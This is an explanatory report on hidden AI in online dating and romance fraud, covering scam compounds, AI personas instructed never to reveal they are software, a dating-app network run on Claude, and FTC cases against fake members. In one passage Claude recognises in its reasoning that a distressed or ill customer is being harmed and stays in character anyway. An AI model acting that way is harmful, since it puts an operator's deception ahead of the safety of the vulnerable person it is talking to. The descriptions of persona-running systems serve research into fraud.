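# Undisclosed AI in Online Dating and Romance Fraud, and Whether Disclosure Laws Help

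## Romance fraud and the ways AI can be hidden in a chat

Romance fraud is taking money from someone by faking a romantic or close personal relationship. The fraudster typically finds the target on a dating app or social network, keeps up the pretence in private messages, and makes excuses for never meeting. This kind of fraud is far older than AI, but one side of the courtship can now be written by a language model, an AI system that replies to text with text, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Fraud groups, some dating-app companies and some ordinary daters use these models to chat with people who believe they are talking to a human. California and the European Union have responded with bot-disclosure laws, which require that people be told when they are dealing with an automated system.

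In the older form of romance fraud, the supposed lover asks for money outright, usually for an emergency such as a hospital bill or being stranded on a business trip. In romance-baiting, a newer form, the fraudster builds trust over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment, most often in cryptocurrency. Victims think they are investing for themselves, perhaps for a shared future, so the standard warning never to send money to someone you have only met online may not seem to apply to them. Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025), in *Victim as a Service*, trace the method to China in early 2016. They note that some fraudsters never ask for money, and instead talk about their own gains until the target asks to join in. Many people know the scheme as "pig butchering", a phrase from the fraudsters, who spoke of fattening their victims before the slaughter. INTERPOL (2024), the international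 police organisation, called for an end to that name because it shames victims and discourages them from coming forward.

### Hook, Line and Sinker

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) divides romance-baiting into three stages. In the first, the Hook, workers send "wrong number" texts or messages from fake profiles in bulk. Over the first few exchanges, they learn the target's name, age, job, family situation and investment experience, and they drop anyone who has little money or replies too rarely.

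The Line is the slow part, in which the worker builds trust over weeks or months by sending daily messages as an invented character with a consistent past. One trafficking survivor described playing a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry, a job that explained her money and that most men would not ask much about. The worker gradually brings up investing, as friendly advice.

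In the Sinker stage, senior staff take over the chat. They bring the victim onto a fraudulent trading platform, often allow a small real withdrawal to make it look legitimate, and then press for larger sums. If the victim tries to take the money out, the staff invent fees and "system errors" until the savings run out or the victim gives up. OpenAI's report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes much the same sequence, with the stages named ping, zing and sting.

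To study romance fraudsters, Spokoyny and colleagues had a language model pose as a target, a 53-year-old software engineer called Jason. One fraudster opened on the social network Truth Social by complimenting Jason's posts. Five days and about a dozen messages later, the fraudster asked to move to WhatsApp or Telegram. The fraudster then sent morning check-ins, photographs, chat about meals and bedtimes, and a link to a bitcoin magazine, casually asking whether Jason had heard of it. On day twelve, the fraudster pushed Jason to install a trading app from outside the official app store.

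Much of the human labour behind such chats comes from scam compounds, guarded sites mostly in Southeast Asia where workers, many of them trafficked, run online fraud. Besides romance fraud, the compounds run fake gambling sites, extort victims and impersonate officials. *A Wicked Problem* (OHCHR, 2026), a report by the UN human rights office, cites estimates of at least 300,000 workers from 66 countries and places 74 per cent of the compounds in the Mekong region. Survivors described walled sites, some of more than 500 acres, with armed guards, supermarkets and casinos. Other operations fit into a single apartment or a hotel. Recruiters had deceived most of the workers about the job or its conditions, and some compounds sold workers to others. *UN report exposes torture, rape in Southeast Asia’s multi-billion-dollar scam centres* (Mishra, 2026) describes a Thai survivor who had to bring in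 $9,500 a day to avoid fines, beatings or sale to another compound.

### What a model needs to play a character

A language model does not by itself retain earlier conversations, so the software around it must send all the text that the next reply should take into account with every request. Keeping up a character for a week therefore depends mostly on that text, which includes instructions, chat history and some form of memory.

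Gressel and colleagues built a system of this kind to chat with volunteers over WhatsApp for seven days. Each morning their software assembled a new prompt for the model. The prompt began with the character's backstory, the aims of the chat, an agenda for the day and style rules, including an instruction never to reveal that the character was an AI. It then gave a short summary of each earlier day, followed by the last twenty messages word for word. New messages were added to the end as they arrived. On day five, for example, the model worked from four summaries and the recent messages rather than the whole conversation, which might have been too long for it to process at once.

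The researchers also used software to make the model's messages look human. By default, a model replies instantly in long, flawless paragraphs, and only when someone writes to it. The software broke replies into short bursts, added small typos, waited some minutes before sending and went offline at night. When the chat fell silent, it used a second request to a model to check whether the volunteer had already said goodnight. If not, it sent a light "checking in" message. The conversational model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial product several generations behind those on sale in late 2026.

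Keeping up a character for a month takes more preparation. Spokoyny and colleagues wrote 37 characters, each with a fixed biography covering height, family, schooling, finances and favourite shows, so that answers in the fourth week would not contradict those in the first. They also set rules for temperament (lonely, trusting, slow to confide) and prepared selfies. Their system kept track of the time of day and continued the conversation when a fraudster moved it to another app, while researchers supervised.

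### Who writes and who sends

A person can hide their use of a language model in a chat without letting it run the conversation. An AI-assisted sender is a person who sends messages that a language model drafted, translated or polished. For example, one sender writes a reply in Chinese and has the model turn it into affectionate Spanish, while another pastes in the target's last message and copies the model's reply. In both cases, a person sees the text and decides to send it.

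An AI persona is an invented character whose messages a language model writes and sends without a person approving each one. Its operator sets up the instructions and may never look at the chat again.

Some arrangements fall between AI that chats unattended and people who use AI to help them write. Anthropic (2026), the developer of Claude, described a network of dating apps where AI personas ran unattended alongside paid human workers. For each person a worker was chatting with, a smaller model proposed three replies and the worker tapped one to send it. If the worker didn't tap one, Claude replied automatically. Such a worker is strictly an AI-assisted sender, because a person sent the message, but the model wrote every word and the worker only picked one of the three replies.

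These distinctions are nearly invisible to the recipient, who in every version wrongly believes that the person in the profile thought of the words. They matter because only the unattended persona is clearly a "bot" in the ordinary sense of an account that runs by itself. A worker who pastes in drafts can truthfully deny being a bot, and a worker who taps suggestions probably can too, though many people would feel cheated by that answer. A rule written for bots may therefore cover one chat and miss another with exactly the same messages. The versions also differ in scale, because a person who must approve every message can keep up only so many chats, while the number of unattended personas depends mainly on how much the operator will pay for computing.

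### Two separate lies

People in these chats can be wrong about whether they are talking to a human, and about what the other side intends, including whether the affection is real, whether the investment exists, and whether anyone plans to meet. These two mistakes are easy to confuse.

Before language models, romance fraudsters lied about their intentions but not about being human. Proof that a human was typing would have protected nobody, even when the photographs showed someone else. People can also hide their use of AI without lying about their intentions. A shy man who lets an assistant hold his conversations for him, for example, may sincerely want to meet the woman he matched with. Jason, the invented software engineer, is a less clear example. He concealed being an AI and took no one's money, but he also feigned an interest in bitcoin to keep the fraudster talking.

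Disclosing that a chatbot is an AI does not rule out fraud either. A chatbot could introduce itself as a chatbot, keep a lonely person company every day, and then recommend a trading platform that its operators control.

A single fraud can also use both chatbots and people to deceive its victims. In an operation that OpenAI named "Date Bait", social media ads for a fictitious dating service led Indonesian men to an AI chatbot instructed to pose as a flirtatious receptionist. The conversation then moved to Telegram, where human operators using ChatGPT worked alongside automated replies. A "mentor" then took over and pressed the men to pay rising prices for a series of "tasks". Although the operators had passed the chatbot off as human at the start, the mentor was, by OpenAI's account, a person using ChatGPT to generate and translate messages, and could have passed any test of being human when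 the men paid.

### Four cases

The four cases in the table cover the main combinations of who writes the messages, who sends them and which lie the recipient is told. A reader can check any disclosure law against them.

| Case | Who writes and who sends | Lie about a human being there | Lie about intentions | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: compound worker | A model drafts, a worker pastes and sends | No, though the worker is not the person in the profile | Yes | The crime syndicate |
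| B: fraud group on a mainstream dating app | A model does both | Yes | Yes | The fraud group |
| C: company with its own dating app | A model does both | Yes | Yes, since no one is there to date | The company, through message credits |
| D: ordinary dater | A model writes; the dater or the assistant sends | Only if the assistant sends by itself | Usually not | The dater |

In Case A, a worker in a scam compound pastes a target's messages into a model and sends the target the reply it drafts. Insiders described this routine to Gressel and colleagues in interviews. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) documents a recent example from Cambodia, probably from around Poipet. Members of the network used ChatGPT to write and translate messages for dating personas, then moved on to fake investments in cryptocurrency and gold once a target trusted them. The worker deceives the target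 about who is writing and why, but the syndicate keeps the proceeds and the worker may gain nothing. The network's accounts also held records of employees' debts, fines and salary deductions, along with conversations about apparent detention and escape attempts, so the one person in a position to tell the target the truth may be a captive.

Case B is a fraud group that opens accounts on a mainstream dating app and has AI personas conduct the Hook and the Line there. The group deceives the target about everything and also deceives the company that runs the app, which takes the accounts for real members. It profits when its own people take over for the Sinker. "Date Bait" is the nearest documented match, but it found its targets through paid ads and Telegram instead of a dating app, mixed automated replies with human ones, and took the money through "tasks" instead of a fake investment.

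In Case C, a company fills its own dating app with AI personas and sells credits for messages, so it earns money from every reply that keeps a customer hopeful. The network of apps that Anthropic uncovered worked this way. The company deceives its customers about whether they are talking to a human and whether a date is possible. It does not invent an emergency or a trading platform, and each payment is small and looks like an ordinary purchase. This still fits the definition of romance fraud because the company takes money by feigning romantic interest, though a customer who has bought a few dozen credits may never think of it as fraud. Unlike the group in Case B, the company does not need to get its accounts past a dating app's moderators, because any moderators work for the company.

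Case D is an ordinary dater with an AI assistant. The dater deceives a match about who is writing, and gains time, better lines or a date that might not otherwise have happened. No money changes hands. How serious the deception is depends on how much the assistant does. Asking it for help with an opening line is little different from asking a witty friend. But if the assistant chats with thirty matches overnight, each of them is talking to software, although the profile shows a real person who may well come on a date. This is not quite an AI persona, because the character is not invented, but during the chat the match is in the same position as the customer in Case C, because no human is reading what they write.

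## What language models do inside scam compounds

The best evidence on Case A, in which a worker pastes a model's drafts into a chat, comes from people who used to do that work. Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from Southeast Asian scam compounds and five victims of romance-baiting. Of the insiders, 115 had held low-level jobs, most of them trafficking survivors. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, smugglers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers reached them through aid organisations, survivor networks and their own field contacts, and interviewed only people who were physically safe and well enough to take part. To protect the interviewees, they took notes instead of recording.

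### How a compound divides the work

A compound usually houses several fraud companies. Its managers supply offices, dormitories and food, and secure protection from the local authorities. The companies have HR departments, formal training, and divisions that run particular kinds of fraud. One insider's company had about 100 people in teams of twelve. Newcomers who finished training joined a "customer attracting" team and sent scripted messages. Team leaders answered their questions and reported anyone who misbehaved to a punishment team.

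The companies also charge their workers inflated prices for amenities, which traps them in debt. One insider was billed for breathing the sea air. Leaving often meant paying a ransom, and one family paid $40,000 to get a relative out of Myanmar. The tools for the scams cost far less. A dating or social media profile set up with someone else's identity documents cost $70 to $100, and a copy of a trading website, including its source code, cost a little over $200.

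According to the study, 87 per cent of the labour in these frauds is routine conversation that a model could readily take over. This figure comes from a single division of about 300 people in Myanmar, which the researchers mapped using floor plans sketched by trafficking victims and staffing data confirmed by HR personnel. About 260 people worked on the Hook and the Line, while the other 40 or so handled the Sinker, money laundering, technical systems and general management.

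It is unclear how far that split holds elsewhere. A division that impersonates police officers, for instance, may need far fewer people to keep up long conversations. The figure also counts workers, so it gives a rough idea of how many jobs are at stake but not of how well a model would do them. Evidence for the handover between the two groups is broader. Gressel and colleagues attribute reports of it to all 145 insiders in the body of their paper and to 127 in an appendix, which is still a large majority. One worker reported not knowing how the company took the money, because another team took over the account once the relationship felt stable.

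### ChatGPT as an office tool

In late 2024 the researchers began asking insiders about AI in more detail. All 34 they asked said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, and 30 described instructions to connect through a VPN, which hides a user's location. Managers told workers to avoid Chinese models because they feared surveillance by the Chinese government.

Workers mostly used ChatGPT to polish, translate and draft messages. They gave it a rough message and asked for a version in a particular voice, such as that of an upper-class professional. They had it translate into Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French or Italian. They also pasted in a target's latest messages, or the whole chat, and asked for a suitable reply. One worker who spoke no English said "It is all ChatGPT now" and preferred it to Google Translate because it could write in different emotional tones.

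Before they had ChatGPT, many workers were already copying and pasting messages from scripts that the company had written. A model's draft can respond to what the target has just said, which a script cannot, and it lets a worker court someone in a language the worker doesn't know. Some workers also used ChatGPT to think up new approaches. In Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025), a former compound worker named Okindo said that some of the approaches he improvised with it could draw in people who had already lost money to fraud. He also described bosses who beat workers for missing their quotas and shocked them with electric batons.

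Automation was much rarer. Gressel and colleagues did not give exact shares for each use of AI. They called a use "routine" if at least 75 per cent of the 34 people described it (26 or more) and "emerging" if fewer than 35 per cent did (11 at most). The language tasks were routine, and so were face-swapping tools for the brief video calls that reassure a doubtful target. Emerging uses included having a model write many variations of a "wrong number" greeting, and managers giving staff collections of proven prompts. A few operations were testing parallel chats, in which one worker has a model answer several targets at the same time.

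Nobody reported a compound that had fully automated the Line. In some compounds, bots sent the greetings and people took over when a target replied. The insiders said cost was the main obstacle to further automation, since trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying to run a model through its API, the interface that lets other software call it. Senior staff still handled the Sinker, a short, decisive stage where a mistake can waste weeks of courtship.

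In the routine uses, a person still reads and sends each draft, so these chats belong to Case A, not Case B.

### What 34 out of 34 can show

The 34 insiders are a purposive sample, meaning that the researchers chose people for what they knew, not at random. In a random sample of all compound workers, 34 out of 34 would mean, with 95 per cent confidence, that roughly nine in ten or more used ChatGPT. This sample can't support that estimate. Several interviewees may also have worked in the same compound or for the same company, and people who get out and reach an aid organisation may differ from those still inside, for example in where they come from and how much English they speak.

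A sample like this is useful for showing that a practice exists and how it works, especially when people who don't know one another describe the same steps. It can also uncover things nobody thought to ask about, such as the ban on Chinese models. It cannot show what share of compounds or chats involves a language model.

No insider reported full automation, but this finding is weaker than the one that everybody used ChatGPT. Most of the insiders were trafficking survivors, and a fully automated operation would have no trafficked workers to escape and describe it to researchers. The senior interviewees, some of them AI specialists, might have heard of such an operation, which partly makes up for this gap. But the last interviews took place in 2025, and the models available at the end of 2026 are considerably more capable.

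### Software built for the trade

A second line of evidence comes from the software. In *Deceptive by Design*, Di Girolamo (2026) examined two sets of tools that workers in Myanmar and the Philippines had named in interviews. He works for C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit research group that carried out the investigation with the Associated Press. The researchers studied the vendors' websites, advertisements and job postings, then downloaded some of the programs and looked for the AI models inside.

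One of the tools, KT Smart Translation, lets a worker log in to accounts on 14 social media platforms and translates the chats in over 100 languages. It stores the logs, so a Chinese-speaking supervisor can read a conversation held in, say, Portuguese. The worker can also open chatbots beside a conversation, including one for role play built on GPT-4. The worker gives it facts about a profession, which it retains, so that someone with little schooling can pass for an engineer.

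Another tool, SCRM Champion, automates more of the work. It gathers messages from 15 platforms into one dashboard, and its AI assistant writes automated replies and suggests follow-ups. Workers can check whether a colleague has already contacted a target and pass the target on. It is essentially the kind of customer database that sales teams use. A sister product, CloudSeven, takes random screenshots of workers' computers and generates reports on their behaviour.

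Di Girolamo found it easier to establish what these programs offer than how compounds use them. "Automated replies" might mean a bot that sends one greeting or a persona that chats for days. The vendor, 007TG, had encrypted SCRM Champion's code, so he could not tell which models it used. 007TG, which also sold CloudSeven, shut down in December 2025 after announcing that hackers had broken into its systems. The code does show that customers can easily change models. CloudSeven can connect to more than 20 American, French and Chinese models and model providers, so an operation that loses access to one can switch to another. Some customers evidently accepted Chinese models, at least for supervising staff.

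*US tech powers global scam industry* (Altoona Mirror, 2026), an Associated Press story, describes how Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man, used software of this kind after traffickers took him to a compound in Myanmar. He posed as Ella, a 28-year-old woman from Singapore, and had four days to make each target fall in love. On a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people across dozens of profiles. Records he smuggled out show about 50,000 targets in at least 17 countries in one month.

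Fifty thousand people in a month is about 1,700 a day, so most of them can't have received much more than an opening message. The numbers fit a workflow in which software sends greetings in bulk and a worker handles the hundred or so people who answer. The worker is still in the chat, but can spend only a few minutes per shift on each target and so has a strong reason to let a model write the messages.

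### Signs of fuller automation in 2026

OpenAI's reports on the networks it has banned give a rough sense of how scammers' use of its models has changed. OpenAI (2025) described a Cambodian operation that used ChatGPT mainly to translate and to generate short comments in Japanese, Chinese and English. A year later, OpenAI banned the network behind "Date Bait", the fictitious dating service that called itself "Klub Romantis" and had a chatbot receptionist. This network had an API account as well as ordinary ChatGPT accounts, and an operator needs the API to run an AI persona unattended.

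The receptionist asked each man to choose from a menu of types of women and relationships, then sent him on with a promo code and a tracking link. The men also saw a feed of AI-generated announcements congratulating invented customers on their prizes. Staff worked in departments called Lead Generation, Reception Team and Supervisor Team. ChatGPT translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and produced daily reports listing a "kill" value for each target, the sum the fraudsters hoped to take from him at the end.

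"Date Bait" fully automated the Hook and, by mixing automated and human replies on Telegram, partly automated the start of the courtship, while people did the extraction. The insiders described automation arriving in the same order. OpenAI estimated that the operation was probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month. The fraudsters' own messages suggested that it took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify those figures, and staff who report to violent bosses have reasons to exaggerate. The fraud was also quick. The chatbot only had to flirt until a man moved to Telegram, which is much easier than posing as a consistent girlfriend for six weeks.

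The Poipet network that OpenAI reported in July 2026 was still recruiting people to chat. Its members used ChatGPT to make social media advertisements for "chatter" jobs that included flights, accommodation, meals, visas and work permits.

Predictions go well beyond the automation seen in these cases. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, told the Associated Press that the world is heading towards a point where "maybe you don't need human scammers anymore". The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) documented criminals' use of generative AI, deepfakes and "automated fraud" in its 2026 threat assessment, according to OCCRP's *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy*. But "automated fraud" can mean anything from bulk text messages to a month of courtship. None of these accounts describes a compound whose AI personas take targets through the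 whole Line unattended. The closest match is the network of dating apps that Anthropic described, which sold message credits and so did not need to lead anyone to a trading platform.

### Raids, sanctions and new buildings

Gressel and colleagues expect raids to speed up automation, because an operation that consists mostly of software is easier to spread out and harder for police to find and seize than a walled site with hundreds of captives inside. They argue that if governments make coerced labour risky enough, language models may be the only way to keep fraud going on its present scale.

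Governments have increased pressure on the compounds. The PBS documentary programme FRONTLINE reported in late 2025 on Myanmar's demolition of the KK Park compound and on American sanctions and prosecutions. The satellite internet service Starlink said it had cut off 2,500 kits near compounds, according to The Journal's *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused*. In December 2025 the Thai military seized a complex at O'Smach in Cambodia where about 10,000 people had worked. The United States has sanctioned its owner, the Cambodian politician Ly Yong Phat, for abuses there, yet reporters who toured the site found signs of construction throughout the grounds, according to OPB's *Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border where 10,000 workers scammed people* (2026). In May 2026 the US Scam Center Strike Force spent four days with Meta, Google, SpaceX and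 others disrupting more than 1.4 million social media and email accounts.

So far the syndicates have mostly responded to crackdowns by moving. Satellite images examined by the Associated Press show at least 25 new compounds inside Myanmar since the crackdown on the Thai border in autumn 2025, and at least 13 of them have used Starlink. In April 2025 UNODC warned of a "potentially irreversible spillover" beyond the region (Taipei Times, 2025). Its regional representative, Benedikt Hofmann, called the expansion partly a hedge against further disruption (JURIST, *UN says Asia cybercrime syndicates expanding global reach with tech-fueled scams*, 2025). By February 2026 Interpol was seeing more centres in the Americas, Africa and the Middle East (The Star, *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in South-East Asia, dupe more victims*, 2026).

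Amerhauser and Goodwin (2026), in *A World of Deceit*, surveyed scam centres in four regions and found them in apartments, villas, small offices and prisons as well as in compounds. Translation and drafting tools now let a handful of people in a rented flat cover languages that once required a large multilingual staff. Raids may thus encourage the use of AI, without ending the use of people, by breaking large sites into small ones that rely on it more heavily. This is an inference, because nobody has compared centres' use of AI before and after a raid.

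### Replacement or higher output

Gressel and colleagues make the fullest case that models will replace the workers. Besides resilience to raids, they list lower cost, the ability to run many chats in many languages, and better results, since a model won more trust than human partners in their own week-long trial. The work is already done by text, much of it scripted, and is divided into stages with a handover at the end, so a syndicate could automate one stage and leave the rest alone. Some syndicates employ AI specialists to work on this. Cost is also becoming less of an obstacle, because the price of running a model has been falling. The researchers had seen more automation of the Hook and the early Line over the previous year, and they consider the replacement of workers close to inevitable.

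Syndicates still have reasons to keep their captives. Compounds collect ransoms from workers' families and sell workers to one another, which they cannot do with software. An AI company can ban an account overnight, and a syndicate without workers could not answer messages until it found another model. Workers can also register accounts and appear on video calls. A worker who can court five times as many targets with AI is worth more than before, which gives the syndicate a reason to recruit more people.

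Suppose AI lets each Hook and Line worker in the 300-person Myanmar division handle five times as many chats. The division could reach the same number of targets with about 52 of these workers instead of 260. Or it could keep all 260 and bring five times as many trusting targets to the Sinker, where the few senior staff would soon be overwhelmed and the bosses would have to train more of them. The outcome depends mainly on whether the syndicate can find that many more people willing to answer a stranger. With a single worker making 50,000 contacts a month, finding people to write to doesn't look like the hard part, though finding people who will reply and who have savings may well be.

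The 2026 evidence suggests that language models are more likely raising scam workers' output than replacing them. Syndicates were building new compounds and advertising for chatters well after good models became cheap enough for everyday use. In November, ABC News' *An African man spent almost a year in Cambodia* (2026) described workers who ran online scams from huge fortified buildings that they could not leave. Replacement could still be happening unnoticed elsewhere, since a few people running AI personas from an office would leave far fewer traces than compounds, which are visible from satellites and whose survivors talk to reporters. Better signs of replacement would be a fall in advertisements for chatters, or bans on fraud networks that hold many API accounts but employ hardly any staff.

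Experts disagree about how automation would affect trafficking. Ling Li, a researcher on the interview study, said AI already writes and sends the first messages in some centres and may eventually take over the later steps (Ang, 2025, *AI may replace people in Southeast Asia's scam complexes*). Stephanie Baroud, an analyst at Interpol, doubted that this would end the trafficking, because the gangs would use their established networks for other purposes.

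Li also expects automation to weaken the campaign against the syndicates. Much of the pressure on Cambodia, Myanmar and Thailand has come from governments whose citizens were in danger, and it has tended to peak after outrages such as the kidnapping of the Chinese actor Wang Xing in Thailand in January 2025. If fewer foreigners end up in the compounds, those governments may lose interest while the fraud continues. Police would also have fewer escaped workers to tell them how the operations run.

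## Dating apps that run AI personas, and daters who let AI write for them

In the compounds, a person still sends most of the messages. The best-documented case of AI personas courting people at scale, with nobody approving what they wrote, is the network of dating apps behind Case C. The business didn't need a compound because it sold the courtship itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a review of misuse of Claude that the company had stopped since December 2025, calls the group GTG-15001, where GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group".

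### Three AI personas for every real person

A studio based in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps, under names such as DONI, JOVIA and GRACECHAT, and to run most of the profiles on them. It advertised the apps as fully human, and its customers were mainly American. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people. The personas sent about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 per person, or fewer than seven a day. The number probably varied widely, with many people leaving after a greeting and a few chatting for hours. A human typing one message a minute for twelve hours a day would send about 10,000 in two weeks, so the studio would have needed well over 200 typists to match this.

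Each match and message used up part of a customer's quota, and customers who ran out could refill it with coins bought in the app. The studio therefore had a reason to keep customers from finding a partner and leaving. Ordinary dating apps have a milder version of this conflict of interest, but they don't normally control the other side of the chat.

About one profile in four belonged to a real person, a gig worker the studio had recruited by invitation. Workers earned money for each message, video call and follow-back on social media, and could cash out once they passed a low threshold. Their main job was to convince customers that the app was authentic, and a few workers could do this for a large number of personas. A customer who matches with ten profiles drawn at random from the feed has about a 94 per cent chance of matching with at least one real person, and so has a good chance of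 getting a video call by continuing to ask for one. The call shows that one match is real, but about seven of the other nine are still likely to be software.

The personas had instructions never to admit they were automated, to make excuses when someone asked for a photo or a call, and to follow a fixed sequence of conversational stages. When no worker was free, the studio's software showed customers fake likes, fake profile visitors and pre-recorded "video". It also tracked which customers had begun to suspect a bot. The studio used other companies' models for smaller jobs, such as scoring how attractive faces were and making avatar pictures.

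Some customers evidently doubted that the personas were real, or there would have been nothing to track. The title of a 2026 story about the apps by the Singapore broadcaster CNA, *‘They did actually feel real’*, suggests that the personas convinced others, but one remark doesn't show how many.

Even less is known about how much money customers lost. 凤凰网's *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026), a Chinese news story on the case, notes that Anthropic had not published the studio's name, the customers' age and sex, or the sums they lost. It compares the apps to 崩老头, a scheme much discussed on the Chinese internet, in which someone uses a fake female profile and constant chat to get men to pay. Anthropic could see the messages that passed through its model but apparently not the studio's accounts, which would be needed to estimate a typical customer's loss.

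### What a single chat could not reveal

Claude wrote the personas' messages, but Anthropic concluded that no single conversation revealed the deception or how the studio made money. The studio's software sent the model only the character and the chat history. The instructions resembled those of an ordinary roleplay or companion app, whose customers know they are chatting with software.

Plenty of people use AI companions knowingly, and some grow very attached to them. *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026) describes Vera, a 44-year-old woman in Massachusetts who is in a relationship with "Theodore". She knows that Theodore is a customised version of Claude, with a strong jaw, brown eyes and a love of woodworking. A request to the model from her chat could look nearly identical to one from the studio's apps, with a name, some hobbies and a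 long affectionate history. The studio's chats were fraudulent because an advertisement promised real people and the feed mixed software with paid workers, but the model received neither the advertisement nor the feed.

The instruction never to admit to being automated is a reason for suspicion, and a developer could reasonably ask more questions of an operator who uses it. But it doesn't show that anyone has misled the customers. An honest companion app may also want its characters to stay in role, since its customers have chosen a fantasy and don't want constant reminders.

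Unlike the fraud, a customer's distress shows in the text whether or not the app is honest. In a small number of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, the text a model writes before its reply, but stayed in character anyway. In some of these exchanges, the customer had disclosed a serious illness or was in acute distress. Staying in character is harder to excuse than failing to spot the fraud, which someone could find only by comparing many accounts, as developers do when they look for abuse. The studio made that comparison harder by buying access through Chinese resellers that let it rotate accounts.

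Anthropic relates the network to an earlier case, a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that its operators marketed to people running romance scams (Anthropic, 2025). They advertised Claude as the "high EQ model" (high emotional intelligence) and offered other models for improving profile pictures. Users could get replies suited to different stages of a scam, in several languages, for targets in the United States, Japan and Korea. The 10,000 figure counts people seeking messages to send, some of them perhaps merely curious, rather than victims. As in Case A, the bot's operators supplied text to people who ran their own frauds, whereas the studio controlled the personas, the app and the payments itself.

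### Fake members before language models

Dating companies created fake members long before software could hold a conversation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued some of them without any law about bots. It relied mainly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A company breaks this rule if it misrepresents a material fact, roughly one that would affect a customer's decision, whether a person or a program makes the false claim.

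The FTC (2014) brought its first case against a dating service over 18 websites owned by JDI Dating, a company based in England. As soon as people set up a free profile, they received messages that seemed to come from members living nearby, but they had to buy a membership for $10 to $30 a month to reply. Almost all the messages came from "Virtual Cupids", computer-generated profiles that JDI designed to look like real people. The only sign of this was a small icon on the profile page, a "v" inside a "C", which the FTC thought users were unlikely to see and even less likely to understand.

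The FTC charged JDI with misrepresenting the source of these messages. It also charged the company with hiding automatic renewals, partly under a separate law on online subscriptions. JDI agreed to pay $616,165 and to tell potential members clearly that they would receive messages from virtual profiles, which is roughly what a bot-disclosure law requires of many companies.

On Ashley Madison, a Canadian-owned site for people seeking affairs, nearly 16 million of the about 19 million American profiles created since 2002 were male. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), staff ran fake "engager profiles" made from the photographs and details of members who had been inactive for at least a year. In 2014 there were 28,417 of these profiles, all but three of them female. They sent winks, automated replies and stock messages to members without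 credits, some of whom then paid to write back.

One of the FTC's five counts was that the company led members to believe that actual women were contacting them. The other four concerned data security and the deletion of profiles, after hackers published the details of 36 million users. The $1.6 million that the operators agreed to pay in the federal and state cases (FTC, 2016) therefore covered much more than the fake women.

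In the court order in that case, the FTC (2016) and the company's lawyers agreed on the term "engager profile" for an account that an employee or agent generates and no actual customer uses. The definition applies whether or not the account is automated. The personas in GTG-15001 would fit it, and so, probably, would the gig workers, who were on the apps to earn money and not to date. The order binds only Ashley Madison's operators, but it shows that a rule can cover fake members regardless of whether a person or an AI writes their messages.

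In the Match.com case, outsiders supplied the fake interest. Free users of the site could not read messages or see who had sent them. According to the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission v. Match Group Inc* (2019), Match emailed these users advertisements like "He just emailed you!" even when its screening had flagged the sender as a likely fraudster. It held flagged messages back from paying subscribers until it had finished its checks, but let them through to free users.

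Between June 2016 and May 2018, people bought 499,691 Match subscriptions within 24 hours of receiving an advertisement that promoted a fraudulent message. Some of them would presumably have subscribed anyway, though Match considered the link close enough to track. The FTC alleged that the advertisements misled people about who was interested in them, and that Match exposed new subscribers to fraud. In 2025 the company agreed to pay $14 million, which the lawyer Sheila Millar describes as a civil penalty. The commitments in the FTC's *Match Group, Inc* case summary concern guarantees, account lockouts and cancellation, so this case is a weaker precedent on faked interest than the other two.

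These schemes didn't need software that could converse, because a wink or a stock message had to work only until the customer paid. A language model can keep the customer talking afterwards, which makes charging by the message worthwhile. The older law still applies, whatever the newer rules in California and the EU may add. An app that promises real people and supplies software instead has misrepresented a material fact, as Ashley Madison was accused of doing. Reaching the defendant is harder. JDI and Ashley Madison's owners were also foreign, but the FTC knew who they were, and they settled. Anthropic has not publicly named the studio in China.

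### AI faces in the advertising

Some dating schemes use AI in their advertising. *Fauxmantic Overtures* (le Roux, 2026), a report for Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, traced 26 dating-themed websites aimed at seniors, wealthy singles and particular ethnic groups. Promoters used AI to generate or enhance images and videos of supposed candidates, which they posted on social media. The pictures were convincing at a glance but often had visible flaws. The sites led to a smaller set of destinations, so losing one site would have done the operators little harm.

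People who registered risked their fees and privacy. Members of the American-run website that le Roux says is behind the network had accused its operator of sharing their personal information with other dating sites, including whether they had HIV. In a 2014 case, plaintiffs won $15 million over a leak of medical information.

Graphika's 2025 study of romance scams found little use of generative AI. Since then, its analysts have increasingly seen scammers use AI-made pictures and text, and invent detailed personas instead of impersonating celebrities or stealing photographs. Some of that rise may come from closer attention, but it fits the spread of cheap image tools. The 26 sites are weaker evidence about hidden chatbots, because a synthetic face in an advertisement does not show who, if anyone, answers the messages.

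### Daters who use the same tools

Ordinary daters (Case D) use many of the same tools. According to the Associated Press (2026), they most often ask a chatbot to draft messages to potential matches and to interpret the replies. One woman, Lansley, switches between ChatGPT and Claude, while others prefer Grok or Gemini. There are also specialised apps, which The Star's *Swiping right on AI* (2026) calls "digital wingmen". CBS News's *Online daters turn to artificial intelligence to help break the digital ice* explains that a dater can upload a screenshot of a chat or profile to Rizz, immediately get opening lines, and then ask for something funnier or more romantic.

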